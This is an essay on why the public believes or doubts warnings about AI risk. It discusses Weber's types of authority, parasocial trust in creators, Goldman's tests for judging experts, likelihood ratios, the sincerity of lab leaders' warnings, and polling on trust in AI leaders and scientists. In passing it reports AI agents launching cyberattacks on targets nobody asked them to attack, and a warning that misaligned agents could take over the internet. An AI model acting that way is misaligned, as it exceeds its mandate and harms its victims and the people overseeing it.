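# Charismatic Authority and Expert Consensus in Public Beliefs About AI Risk

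## Charismatic authority, expert authority and parasocial trust

Public beliefs about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) rest mostly on testimony, because few people can examine an AI system, follow the technical research or judge forecasts about future systems. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence appeal to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Suppose a listener encounters that sentence in three settings. The head of an AI company reads it to a Senate committee. A panel of scientists prints it in a report, with references and a note of dissent. The host of a YouTube channel, whom the listener has watched every week for four years, says it to the camera and looks shaken. The claim and the evidence for it are the same each time, but the listener's reasons for accepting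 it differ. The company head seems to have inside knowledge of what is coming, the panel has credentials and procedures, and the host feels like a friend.

Warnings about AI range from lost jobs and the misuse of AI for fraud, hacking or weapons to existential risk, which means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over humanity's future. The type of risk affects whom it makes sense to believe. A labour economist may have solid knowledge about jobs and a virologist about pathogens, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

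Three responses to a speaker are easy to confuse. A person can trust a lab leader (the head or a founder of a company that builds advanced AI) to act well, believe a lab leader's warning, or hold a belief that would weaken if the evidence for it did. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a person may believe a lab leader's warning while thinking the lab leader reckless, and someone who accepts a warning on a favourite podcaster's word may go on accepting it whatever researchers find.

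### Weber's three types of authority

The word "charisma" comes from early Christianity, where it meant a gift of grace. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) made it one of three grounds on which people regard authority as legitimate. Traditional authority belongs to whoever holds a position that custom has made sacred, such as that of a hereditary chief, and custom also limits what the chief may ask. Legal-rational authority belongs to an impersonal order of rules, and officials share in it only while in office and within the office's remit. Charismatic authority belongs to an individual in whom followers see exceptional powers or qualities, and they obey out of personal trust. Weber expected real cases to mix the three.

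Weber defined charisma by how followers regard a leader, and he declined to ask whether the leader truly had the gift. He put Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, on the same level as conventionally admired heroes and saviours, even though he thought Smith might have been a sophisticated swindler. Calling an AI executive or a campaigner charismatic therefore describes how an audience regards that person, not whether the person's warnings are sound.

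To keep their followers' recognition, charismatic leaders must also provide a sign or proof, originally a miracle. Weber thought that a leader who goes for long without success, especially one who brings followers no benefit, will probably lose authority. His starkest example is imperial China, where a drought or flood could force the emperor to do public penance or even abdicate, because the misfortune showed that he lacked the virtue of a legitimate Son of Heaven. Yet charismatic leaders regard recognition as a duty their followers owe them, not as a vote. When two such leaders clash, no rule can settle the dispute, so they fight it out, and the loser is considered a wrongdoer.

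Lab leaders prove themselves mostly by building products that work. A working product is good evidence that they can build AI systems, but audiences may also take it as evidence that they can foresee the consequences of those systems, which is a different ability. People who warn of catastrophe cannot offer comparable proof in time for it to be useful. Prophets, whom Weber counted among the bearers of charisma, faced the same problem.

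Weber's concept of charismatic authority applies only loosely to public beliefs about AI risk. He defined authority as the likelihood that a given group will obey commands with at least a minimum of willingness, and he expressly excluded influence that comes from attractiveness or from skill in sport or discussion. A chief executive has this kind of authority over employees but not over a television audience, which is asked only to believe. A purely charismatic leader also scorns a regular income, which no company head can do. The part of the concept that still applies is personal trust in someone's perceived gifts, which can lead people to believe claims as well as obey commands, though it seldom appears alone. Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist who introduced the 1947 English translation of *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, observed that people in office tend to claim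 obedience on the strength of their own prestige, and that others tend to grant it. Similarly, when the head of an AI company testifies to a legislature, many listeners may be responding to the person rather than the office.

### Where experts fit

Expert authority rests on recognised competence in a field and on that field's methods for checking claims. At first sight, it is a form of Weber's legal-rational authority, since he described bureaucracy as control through knowledge and treated technical competence as the usual condition for holding office.

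Parsons thought that this confused the authority of office with the authority of expertise. In a footnote to the translation of Weber (1947), he pointed out that a company treasurer has the power to sign very large cheques, though nobody supposes the treasurer is better at signing them than the bank clerk who cashes them. A physician in private practice, by contrast, holds no office in Weber's sense and cannot compel anyone, yet patients mostly follow the doctor's orders because they believe the doctor has knowledge they lack and will use it for their benefit. They cannot criticise the advice in detail, so they take it on authority. Degrees and licences support that belief, so it does not depend entirely on the impression one doctor makes. Organisations of experts also differ from Weber's bureaucracy, in which officials stand in a strict hierarchy. Parsons saw universities as nearer to a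 "company of equals".

According to *Professionalism between the authority of expertise*, the organisational theorist Charles Perrow thought this footnote was possibly the most important in the history of the subject, but added that Weber never drew the distinction. Other sociologists have tried to repair Weber's scheme by adding a fourth type of authority, but have not agreed on what it should be. Willer (1967), in *Max Weber's Missing Authority Type*, proposed an "ideological" authority that rests on faith in a rationalised set of norms. *Substantive-rational authority*, an article in the *Journal of Classical Sociology*, proposes the type named in its title to account for both doctors and Soviet leaders.

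In Parsons's example, the patient has to believe that the doctor is competent and means well. A scientist who warns of an AI catastrophe asks the public to believe the same two things on less evidence. No licence certifies forecasters of advanced AI, and the public has no equivalent of a doctor's earlier patients to ask.

### Parasocial relationships

A YouTube host usually has neither an office nor a gift that sets the host above ordinary people, but does have the kind of tie to viewers that Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described in 1956. Writing about the then-new media of radio, television and film, they coined the term "para-social relationship" for a "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer" (quoted in Reagle, *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*). The spectator comes to feel acquainted with a performer who can hint at reciprocity but cannot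 provide it, because the performer does not know that the spectator exists.

Performers have to work to create the illusion of intimacy. *Our Unseen Friend* (Conner, 2015), a study of the folk singer Woody Guthrie's years on Los Angeles radio, lists the techniques that Horton and Wohl identified: a casual manner, small talk that leaves room for an imaginary reply, and direct address to the people at home. They thought the most successful technique was to treat the supporting cast as close friends, so that the viewer felt included in the circle. Guthrie had worked out much of this two decades before Horton and Wohl. He called his listeners "our Unseen Friend", begged them for letters, and told them that he had a picture of them in his mind just as they had one of him. Long podcast conversations about AI rely on similar techniques, and the point about the supporting cast suggests that a guest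 who warns about AI may benefit from listeners' sense of intimacy with the host.

Fame alone does not create a parasocial bond. In *The majority cult*, Meyrowitz distinguishes the celebrity, whom many people have heard of, from the "media hero", whose accomplishments inspire awe, and the "media friend", whom people feel they know. The media hero resembles Weber's charismatic leader. People admire heroes from a distance, but media friends keep them company at home or in the car. Unlike Weber's leader, who imposes duties, media friends ask for nothing, and Meyrowitz suspects that their consistency makes them seem more reliable than the people their audience actually deals with.

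Charisma and parasocial trust should also fail for different reasons. Meyrowitz argues that a revelation that would ruin a hero may only deepen the attachment to a media friend, whereas a story of cruelty off camera can end that attachment because it suggests that the warmth was an act. If so, a creator may lose little trust by making a bad forecast about AI but a great deal by hiding a sponsor. However, Meyrowitz relies on examples, and one person can fill all the roles, as John Lennon did.

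Creators who post their own material on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram or podcasts earn a living from the parasocial ties they form with their audience. *Remember to vote!* (Pöyry and Reinikainen, 2024) includes the ability to make money from a following in its definition of an influencer. MediaWell's research review *Like & Subscribe* (2026) traces the authority of the health and legal influencers who flourished during the COVID-19 pandemic to parasocial ties and an air of authenticity, since most had no relevant training or affiliation. It attributes part of their rise to some loss of trust in official sources, whose guidance kept changing as the science did. Parsons had similarly argued that charisma thrives where established routines and expectations have broken down.

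Punishment can also help a creator. After YouTube banned the influencer Andrew Tate in 2022 under its rules on hate speech and harmful content, he presented the ban as a sign that the establishment wanted to silence a truth-teller, and his audience arguably grew, according to MediaWell. This looks more like a charismatic leader proving himself than like friendship, so some creators probably hold both charismatic and parasocial trust.

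Conner notes that research after Horton and Wohl found that parasocial relationships mostly resemble acquaintance more than close friendship. Schramm, Liebers and colleagues (2024), in *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters*, reviewed 281 studies from 2016 to 2020. They distinguish parasocial interaction, which happens while someone is watching or listening, from the parasocial relationship, which lasts between encounters and from which parasocial trust grows. Surveys made up 59% of the studies and experiments 25%, so much of the work can show that attachment and persuasion are correlated, but not which causes the other. Most samples were young and predominantly female. Only 3% of the studies dealt with radio, music or podcasts, which is a gap because AI risk is discussed so much on podcasts. Closeness also does not necessarily bring more influence.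 In a Finnish experiment by Pöyry and Reinikainen, an influencer's appeal to vote worked no better overall than a politician's.

### Source credibility

Source credibility is an audience's judgement of how competent and honest a speaker is. Aristotle thought a persuasive speaker needed practical intelligence, a virtuous character and goodwill. In the 1950s the Yale Group, a team of persuasion researchers, reduced the list to expertise and trustworthiness, according to *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*. Some later credibility scales include goodwill again. *There is not one public*, a study of how Americans see scientists who work on heatwaves and salmonella, measures competence, integrity and goodwill separately.

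Measuring these qualities separately makes sense because people often rate the same speaker high on one and lower on another. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, scientists scored 4.02 out of 5 for competence but 3.62 on an overall index that also includes benevolence, integrity and openness, so those other qualities must have scored lower than competence on average. An American survey described in *They never appear on TV and if they have, I might have missed that moment* found a sharper split. Respondents saw scientists, engineers and professors as highly competent but low in warmth, a combination that earns respect but not necessarily trust.

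Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found that American adults viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. The difference came from a judgement about prudence, specifically the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. People can believe this and still accept that AI scientists know their subject. But the belief may count against AI scientists even when they are the ones warning that AI research is going wrong.

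An audience may accept that the head of an AI company understands the technology but still distrust their warnings about its risks, because talk of AI's immense power also advertises the product. By contrast, a content creator may seem sincere without knowing whether their claims are true.

### Who gives the warnings

Seven kinds of speaker recur in the public debate over AI risk, and audiences have reasons both to believe and to doubt each of them.

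| Speaker | Examples | Reason for belief | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic | They see unreleased systems and have built successful ones | They profit from AI and from talk of its power |
| Academic scientists | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Their peers have tested their work | Knowing how AI works is not the same as forecasting its effects |
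| Former insiders | Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 | They know a company from within and no longer draw its salary | Their knowledge ages, and some may bear a grudge |
| Campaigners | Eliezer Yudkowsky, the group PauseAI | They have given years to the cause | They would find it hard to change their minds |
| Creators | Hank Green, Joe Rogan | They are familiar and seem candid | They live by attention and often lack training |
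| Politicians | US senator Bernie Sanders | They answer to voters and can call witnesses | They have party and electoral interests |
| Clergy | Pope Leo XIV | They speak from a moral tradition | They have no technical standing |

Politicians and clergy draw on Weber's other types of authority. A senator's authority comes from a legal office, while a pope's comes from tradition and from what Weber called the charisma of office, which passes with the position and no longer depends on the individual. Neither office confers competence in computer science, but a senator or a pope may reach people who would never listen to a computer scientist.

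These kinds overlap, and so do the forms of authority. Geoffrey Hinton is both an academic scientist and a former insider. He worked on neural networks, the technique behind current AI, for decades when most of the field thought them a dead end. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His expert authority is as solid as any in the field, since other researchers have checked his results and built an industry on them. But the public story about him also has the features of Weber's charismatic authority. Journalists call him the "godfather of AI". His vindication after long years out of fashion serves as the sign of charisma, and his resignation from a well-paid post suits a man with a mission.

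Hinton's expert and charismatic authority support different claims. When he explains how a neural network learns, the listener is relying on a field that can correct him. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20%. No accepted method in computer science yields that number, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, thinks the danger is far smaller. Hinton may still be right, but a listener who adopts the figure because it is his has shifted from relying on expert authority to relying on charismatic authority, probably without noticing, and may do so several times in one interview.

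## When a warning one cannot check deserves belief

People who cannot check a warning about AI may still be able to check the person who gives it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a novice who hears two rival experts can have good reason to believe one over the other. He rejected the view of some philosophers that a layperson's trust in experts has to be blind. A juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight, and Goldman thought novices could sometimes check experts in a similar way. He listed five kinds of evidence they might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar ratings, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

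### Goldman's evidence applied to AI

Novices can rarely follow an expert's arguments to the end. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if outsiders can tell too. The claim that a training method leaves an AI system with hidden goals is esoteric, while the claim that an AI agent broke into a company's computers is closer to exoteric, because the company can confirm it. Novices can also judge a debate indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point and the rival never has a reply, the first expert probably knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into speed and polish, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. A podcast guest who talks about AI for three hours without an opponent shows plenty of polish, but listeners have no rebuttals to judge.

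Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they get their opinions from each other. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word, however many followers there are, just as a rumour becomes no more likely to be true when another person repeats it. A novice should therefore ask how AI experts came to agree, as well as how far they agree, which varies from claim to claim. An expert who learned an argument from a colleague can still add support if they looked for flaws and would have rejected the argument had they found any.

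Credentials are more useful for telling experts from amateurs than for choosing between experts who disagree. Hinton and LeCun share a Turing Award, which is good evidence that both understand neural networks, but it is no reason to trust one over the other on the risk of human extinction from AI.

Novices can often find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In the AI debate, people on both sides have something to gain. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Researchers who study the dangers need grants, and Goldman notes that a whole field may overstate its evidence to outsiders to attract money.

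Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. Ordinary people cannot predict whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people do not. Forecasts of human extinction cannot build up a record like this, because no one would be left to check one that came true. Survival would not show that a forecaster who put the chance of extinction at 10% was wrong, since that forecaster already thought survival much more likely.

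The best substitute for checking a warning is the forecaster's record on nearer events, though even these predictions can be hard to score. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Laypeople would notice a takeover, but a year without one would not prove him wrong, because he was describing what such a swarm could do. Hinton has admitted one large error, saying in 2023 that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more (SBS, *The 'godfather' of AI has quit Google*). His record is still disputed. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked his predictions, and Hinton responded in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Even a perfect record on the pace of AI progress would not show that someone can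 predict whether people will keep control of AI.

Goldman called his own conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is gloomier about whether novices can reliably reach better-justified judgements by assessing experts in this way. On extinction, the gloomier view seems closer to the truth, because there are no track records to check and experts on both sides have comparable credentials. Novices can still consider experts' interests and independence, and simple probability theory shows how much difference each can make.

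### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a warning is the probability that the speaker would give it if the danger were real, divided by the probability that they would give it if the danger were not real. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI poses a grave danger. A certain scientist would warn of it with 80% probability if the danger were real and 40% if it were not, so the ratio is 2. Out of 100 equally likely worlds, 10 would be dangerous and 90 safe, and the scientist would give the warning in 8 of the dangerous ones and 36 of the safe ones. Hearing the warning therefore raises the listener's estimate from 10% to 8 in 44, or about 18%. Silence would instead have lowered it to about 4%.

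The calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by a ratio of 2 gives 2 to 9, which is again about 18%. The ratios below are invented for illustration, and the listener starts at 10% each time.

| Who gives the warning | Combined likelihood ratio | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker who would warn whatever the facts | 1 | 10% |
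| A speaker twice as likely to warn if the danger is real | 2 | 18% |
| A speaker who pays a high price to warn | 10 | 53% |
| Ten independent experts with a ratio of 1.5 each | 57.7 | 86.5% |
| Ten experts who all repeat one source with a ratio of 1.5 | 1.5 | 14% |

If a speaker would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning gives listeners no reason to change their minds, even if the speaker is eloquent, sincere and right. Ten independent experts can together provide strong evidence even though each provides only weak evidence. If each expert's warning is 1.5 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, all ten warnings together are 57.7 times as likely. If the experts are all repeating one source, their warnings provide no more evidence than that source does.

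Goldman proved that once a listener has heard one expert, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Even a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Most groups of real experts fall somewhere between full independence and pure repetition, so a novice who hears ten of them warn about AI will rarely know what probability between 14% and 86.5% to give the warning.

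The ratio of 10 for a warning that involves a large sacrifice also assumes a lot. People rarely make such a sacrifice for a claim they do not believe, so it is good evidence of sincerity. It is much weaker evidence of good judgement, since martyrs have died for incompatible religions. Suppose a perfectly honest speaker becomes convinced of the danger in 60% of dangerous worlds and 40% of safe ones, and warns exactly when convinced. That speaker's ratio is 1.5, even if the speaker gives up a fortune to give the warning.

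### Are lab leaders' warnings against their interest?

A statement against interest is a claim that harms its speaker's interests, which may make it more believable. A public dispute over whether lab leaders' warnings qualify began in September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

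Alexander thinks it is clearly false that such warnings are a corporate plot. He argues that researchers with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that several company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. In 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei was discussing whether superintelligence might destroy humanity. The warnings also annoy people the companies need. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that even officials who favour AI wish its founders would stop talking and build their products safely. Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary".

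Critics see several ways the warnings could benefit those who issue them. The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction helps to sell AI, "intentional or not", because a technology that could end civilisation must seem able to handle office email. According to Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accept that some people who sign public warnings are sincere, but think that others are hyping their products to attract investment. A former OpenAI staff member quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) says that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms, such as the military use of AI.

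Other critics suspect the companies of wanting rules that suit them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he says, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already uses. Karpf writes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". He also doubts that outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent of it.

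These arguments are partly about different things. Serazio's point holds even if every lab leader is sincere, and Karpf's complaint is about whether to trust Amodei with power, not whether AI is dangerous. The digital rights group Fight for the Future separated trust from belief in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Its director, Evan Greer, said that people cannot really trust anything these "self-interested billionaires" say, yet should believe them when they say their technology is dangerous. That makes sense if they would rather not admit the danger or if there is other evidence for it, but less sense if they also use the danger to advertise their technology.

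The dispute is about the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a lab leader would issue these warnings if the danger were not real. If warnings sell products or keep out competitors, that probability is quite high and the ratio is close to 1, so the warnings should barely change a listener's beliefs. Several kinds of evidence could help settle the dispute.

The best evidence so far comes from what lab leaders said before they had a product to advertise, and it suggests they were sincere. Private statements are useful for a similar reason, since they are not made to impress customers. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of a policy adviser, hired by Amodei at OpenAI in 2017, who proposed to executives a coalition of AI companies to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. However, old statements cannot show why a company chooses to publicise its warnings more now,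 and in September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

What AI company leaders tell investors is another test of whether they believe their own warnings. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its prospectus, which describes the company and its risks to potential shareholders. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in its section on risks, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company's lawyers would list an alarming risk whether or not its executives worried about it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down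 "quite a lot". If talk of extinction were mainly a way to excite investors, Anthropic would have had good reason to include more of it. But one might also expect leaders who thought the danger was grave to warn prospective shareholders more bluntly.

A leader's warning is more credible if the company gives something up without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but he made slowing down depend on an industry-wide agreement, which he said would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cynic would ask for such an agreement, but so would a sincere leader who feared that stopping alone would hand the lead to somebody more reckless, so the request does little to distinguish them. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of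 its most advanced models, which is closer to a real sacrifice, depending on how long the pause lasted and what it delayed. Leading companies' support for a law that hurt them more than their smaller rivals would be even stronger evidence of sincerity.

The anger in Washington is harder to interpret. Harm to the speaker is a sign of sincerity only if the speaker expected it, and an advertising campaign can backfire too. If lab leaders keep repeating the warnings now that the political damage is clear, and continue after their companies' shares go on sale, the theory that the warnings are advertising will look weaker.

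### Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton's resignation is the best-known case of someone giving up a position to warn about AI. He said he could not discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business as long as Google was paying him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*. He applied the same reasoning to praise, saying his good opinion of Google would be "much more credible" once he had left. The resignation therefore made him more credible, both because it removed an interest that might have kept him quiet and because it required a sacrifice. He also admitted to concerns about his own part in developing the technology, which few people would do for effect.

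Hinton's sacrifice was modest, though. He was 75, as DW reported, and had worked at Google only part-time for a decade, according to WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*. Google described his departure as a retirement. He said the company had "acted very responsibly", so he was not antagonizing a powerful former employer. His departure also made news around the world, which brought him an audience.

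Younger people have risked more. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to Alexander. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the industry was gambling with people's lives, probably gave up millions. Karl Bode (2026) stresses in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that Coxon was 27 and had been at the company for only four months. That limits how much Coxon could have learned there, but it does not make his sacrifice less sincere.

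The public also hears more from employees who resign than from those who stay. If a thousand employees see the same evidence and three leave in alarm, journalists will interview those three. The other 997 also have opinions, although they have a financial reason to hold them.

### Evidence-tracking and durable opinion

An opinion tracks evidence if it changes when the evidence changes and would not have changed the same way otherwise. An opinion is durable if it lasts after the speaker, campaign or news story that produced it has faded from public attention. An opinion can be true, durable or both without tracking evidence.

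Suppose that in 2015 a teenager watches a film about murderous machines and decides that AI agents will one day attack computers nobody told them to attack. In 2026 OpenAI's agents do so. The belief turned out to be true, but the viewer would have held it just as firmly if every AI agent had behaved perfectly. Conversely, someone who listened carefully to Hinton when he thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 years off may have followed the best evidence available and still been badly wrong.

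Laypeople can track evidence through an expert only if the expert responds to evidence, they hear about it when the expert's view changes, and they are as willing to follow the expert towards less worry as towards more. Hinton's changing estimates are a test of these conditions. Alexander quotes him in 2023 as putting the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. By October 2026, less than two years after his estimate of 10 to 20%, he was saying "I'm not a doomer" and giving a 1% chance, according to the headline of Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*. The figures may not all refer to the same outcome or period. Still, anyone who was alarmed in 2023 purely on Hinton's authority now has a reason to be less alarmed, and anyone who quotes the old number and ignores the new one was probably not relying on his expertise.

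A warning deserves more belief when the speaker says what changed their mind. Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the systems of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, and he named the events of 2026 that had persuaded him to slow down. A listener can check whether those events took place, and can ask what would persuade him to speed up again. This partly answers a worry about his long history of warnings. He has been concerned since 2013, which makes him look sincere, but his original concern cannot have come from the behaviour of today's systems.

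It is hard to tell whether public opinion tracks evidence. In late summer 2026, people heard about misbehaving AI agents at about the same time as warnings from lab leaders, so any later rise in public concern could have come from the incidents, the speakers or both. It is easier to tell when an incident gets little comment from famous people, when a famous person issues a warning though nothing new has happened, or when the news about AI safety is good.

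## Whom people tell pollsters they trust about AI

Pollsters have often asked whether people trust the leaders of AI companies to behave well, but seldom whether people believe those leaders' warnings. In September 2026, about three-quarters of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders, yet about half thought that those who warn of human extinction mean what they say.

### Leaders of AI companies

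In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 45% of American adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% answered "not so much", 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. Respondents rated the leaders as a group, and the question didn't specify what they were being trusted with. One person may have been thinking of Altman's honesty and another of data centres and electricity bills. YouGov's one-question poll from 13 November, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), was just as broad, covering the leaders "of major AI companies". Someone who thinks that Amodei is honest but reckless has no obvious way to answer it.

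In August 2026, the business channel CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. A majority distrusted each leader. According to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026), Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%, followed by Altman (31%), Elon Musk of SpaceX (30%) and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (29%). Huang came next, ahead of Sundar Pichai of Google (26%) and Amodei (24%). Peter Thiel (21%) and Alex Karp (19%) of the data company Palantir came last. In a sample of this size, chance alone can shift each figure by about three points, so the differences between Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg could be due to chance.

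Some of the leaders may have scored badly because few young people know who they are. Lahiri, in *AI has failed to win people's trust*, reports that 65% distrusted Nadella and 81% distrusted Karp. For each man, the shares who trusted and distrusted him add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that respondents could not say they had never heard of him. If 40% of respondents had never heard of Amodei and all of them said they did not trust him, the 24% who trusted him would be two-fifths of those who knew who he was. Nearly everyone has heard of Musk, so the 30% who trusted him needs little correction. Without a measure of name recognition, nobody can tell how much of the ranking reflects fame rather than trust.

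Amodei's low score does not show that his warnings have reduced trust in him. CNBC's poll came out a month before he called for a slowdown. Karp, who scored lowest, runs a company known for its work for the Pentagon and immigration authorities, so young people were probably thinking about more than the risks of advanced AI when they answered.

Part of the distrust may have little to do with AI. In *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* (2026), Stewart and Tanner see young people's hostility as the continuation of a decade of falling trust in technology and social media firms. People are also wary of businesses that merely use AI. Gallup found in 2026 that most Americans had little or no trust in businesses to use it responsibly, and that trust had declined. In Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), which reports on the same series of surveys, 79% of people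 aged 18 to 29 did not trust businesses with AI, more than in any other age group. That question covers all businesses that use AI, including banks and supermarkets with chatbots. To find out whether people distrust AI leaders in particular, a pollster would have to ask about them and about other executives, such as the heads of drug companies, in the same survey.

### Scientists who study AI

Walter and his co-authors did make such a comparison for scientists. They used a scale of 13 statements that fall into five groups:

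- **Credibility:** whether scientists are competent, are trustworthy and share the respondent's values.
- **Prudence:** whether they cut corners, feel superior to others or create unintended consequences that replace old problems with new ones.
- **Unbiasedness:** whether they reach unbiased conclusions and can overcome human and political biases.
- **Self-correction:** whether they catch mistakes, take responsibility for them and prevent fraud.
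- **Benefit:** whether their findings help the country and people like the respondent.

Respondents came from a national panel that a polling firm recruited by random sampling. They answered questions about climate scientists in November 2023 and about AI scientists in February 2024 and February 2025, when 1,716 people took part. Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher is always more favourable.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania ran the surveys and has published percentages from the November 2023 and February 2024 rounds. It called the AI group "scientists studying AI", which could include both a professor who warns about AI and an engineer who builds it.

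| Share of US adults who | Scientists | Climate scientists | Scientists studying AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree they are competent | 70% | 62% | 49% |
| Agree they are trustworthy | 59% | 54% | 28% |
| Agree they share the respondent's values | 36% | 38% | 15% |
| Agree their findings benefit people like the respondent | 60% | 44% | 35% |
| Agree their findings benefit the country | 66% | 50% | 41% |
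| Have a great deal or a lot of trust in them to act in the best interest of people like the respondent | 36% | 39% | 12% |

About half of Americans thought AI scientists were competent, but only about one in eight strongly trusted them to act in the interest of ordinary people. The rest did not necessarily distrust them. Walter and colleagues report that AI scientists' average trustworthiness score in February 2024 was 2.99, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale. Roughly as many people therefore called them untrustworthy as called them trustworthy (28%), and a large group probably had no view either way.

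Walter and his co-authors attribute AI scientists' poor ratings to the belief that AI science has unintended consequences. In the Annenberg figures, 59% of respondents held that belief and 9% rejected it, and AI scientists scored lowest on this statement in both years. But scientists in general also scored poorly on it. In 2025 the gap between the two groups was 0.52 points for unintended consequences, about the same as for shared values (0.52) and personal benefit (0.54), and smaller than for trustworthiness (0.59). The gap averaged only 0.23 across all three prudence statements, compared with 0.46 for credibility and 0.52 for benefit.

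The comparison with climate scientists fits the explanation better. Its widest gap was on unintended consequences (0.66), but the gaps on trustworthiness (0.65) and shared values (0.64) were almost as wide. Together, the scores suggest that people doubt whether AI scientists are on their side as much as they doubt whether the scientists are careful.

AI scientists' ratings came closest to those of scientists in general on self-correction, where they were about 0.1 points lower. The public seems to think that AI scientists check their claims almost as well as other scientists do. The overall ratings did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, although many more people were using AI by then.

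Liberals and conservatives also differed much less in their views of AI scientists than in their views of climate scientists or scientists in general. On the 5-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. For AI scientists, the difference was 0.48 in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Political ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists but only 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2025. Adding media habits raised these shares to 49% and 7%.

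The divide is narrower because liberals' usual goodwill towards science mostly did not extend to AI, not because conservatives warmed to AI scientists. Across the 13 statements, AI scientists scored about a third of a point lower on average than scientists in general in 2025. For the political gap to shrink by more than half a point at the same time, liberals must have marked AI scientists down much more than conservatives did.

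The most likely reason is that the parties and their favoured media had not yet taken opposite sides on AI the way they did long ago on climate change. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter says AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet". His latest data are from February 2025, well before AI became an issue in the 2026 midterm elections.

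### Friends, officials and creators

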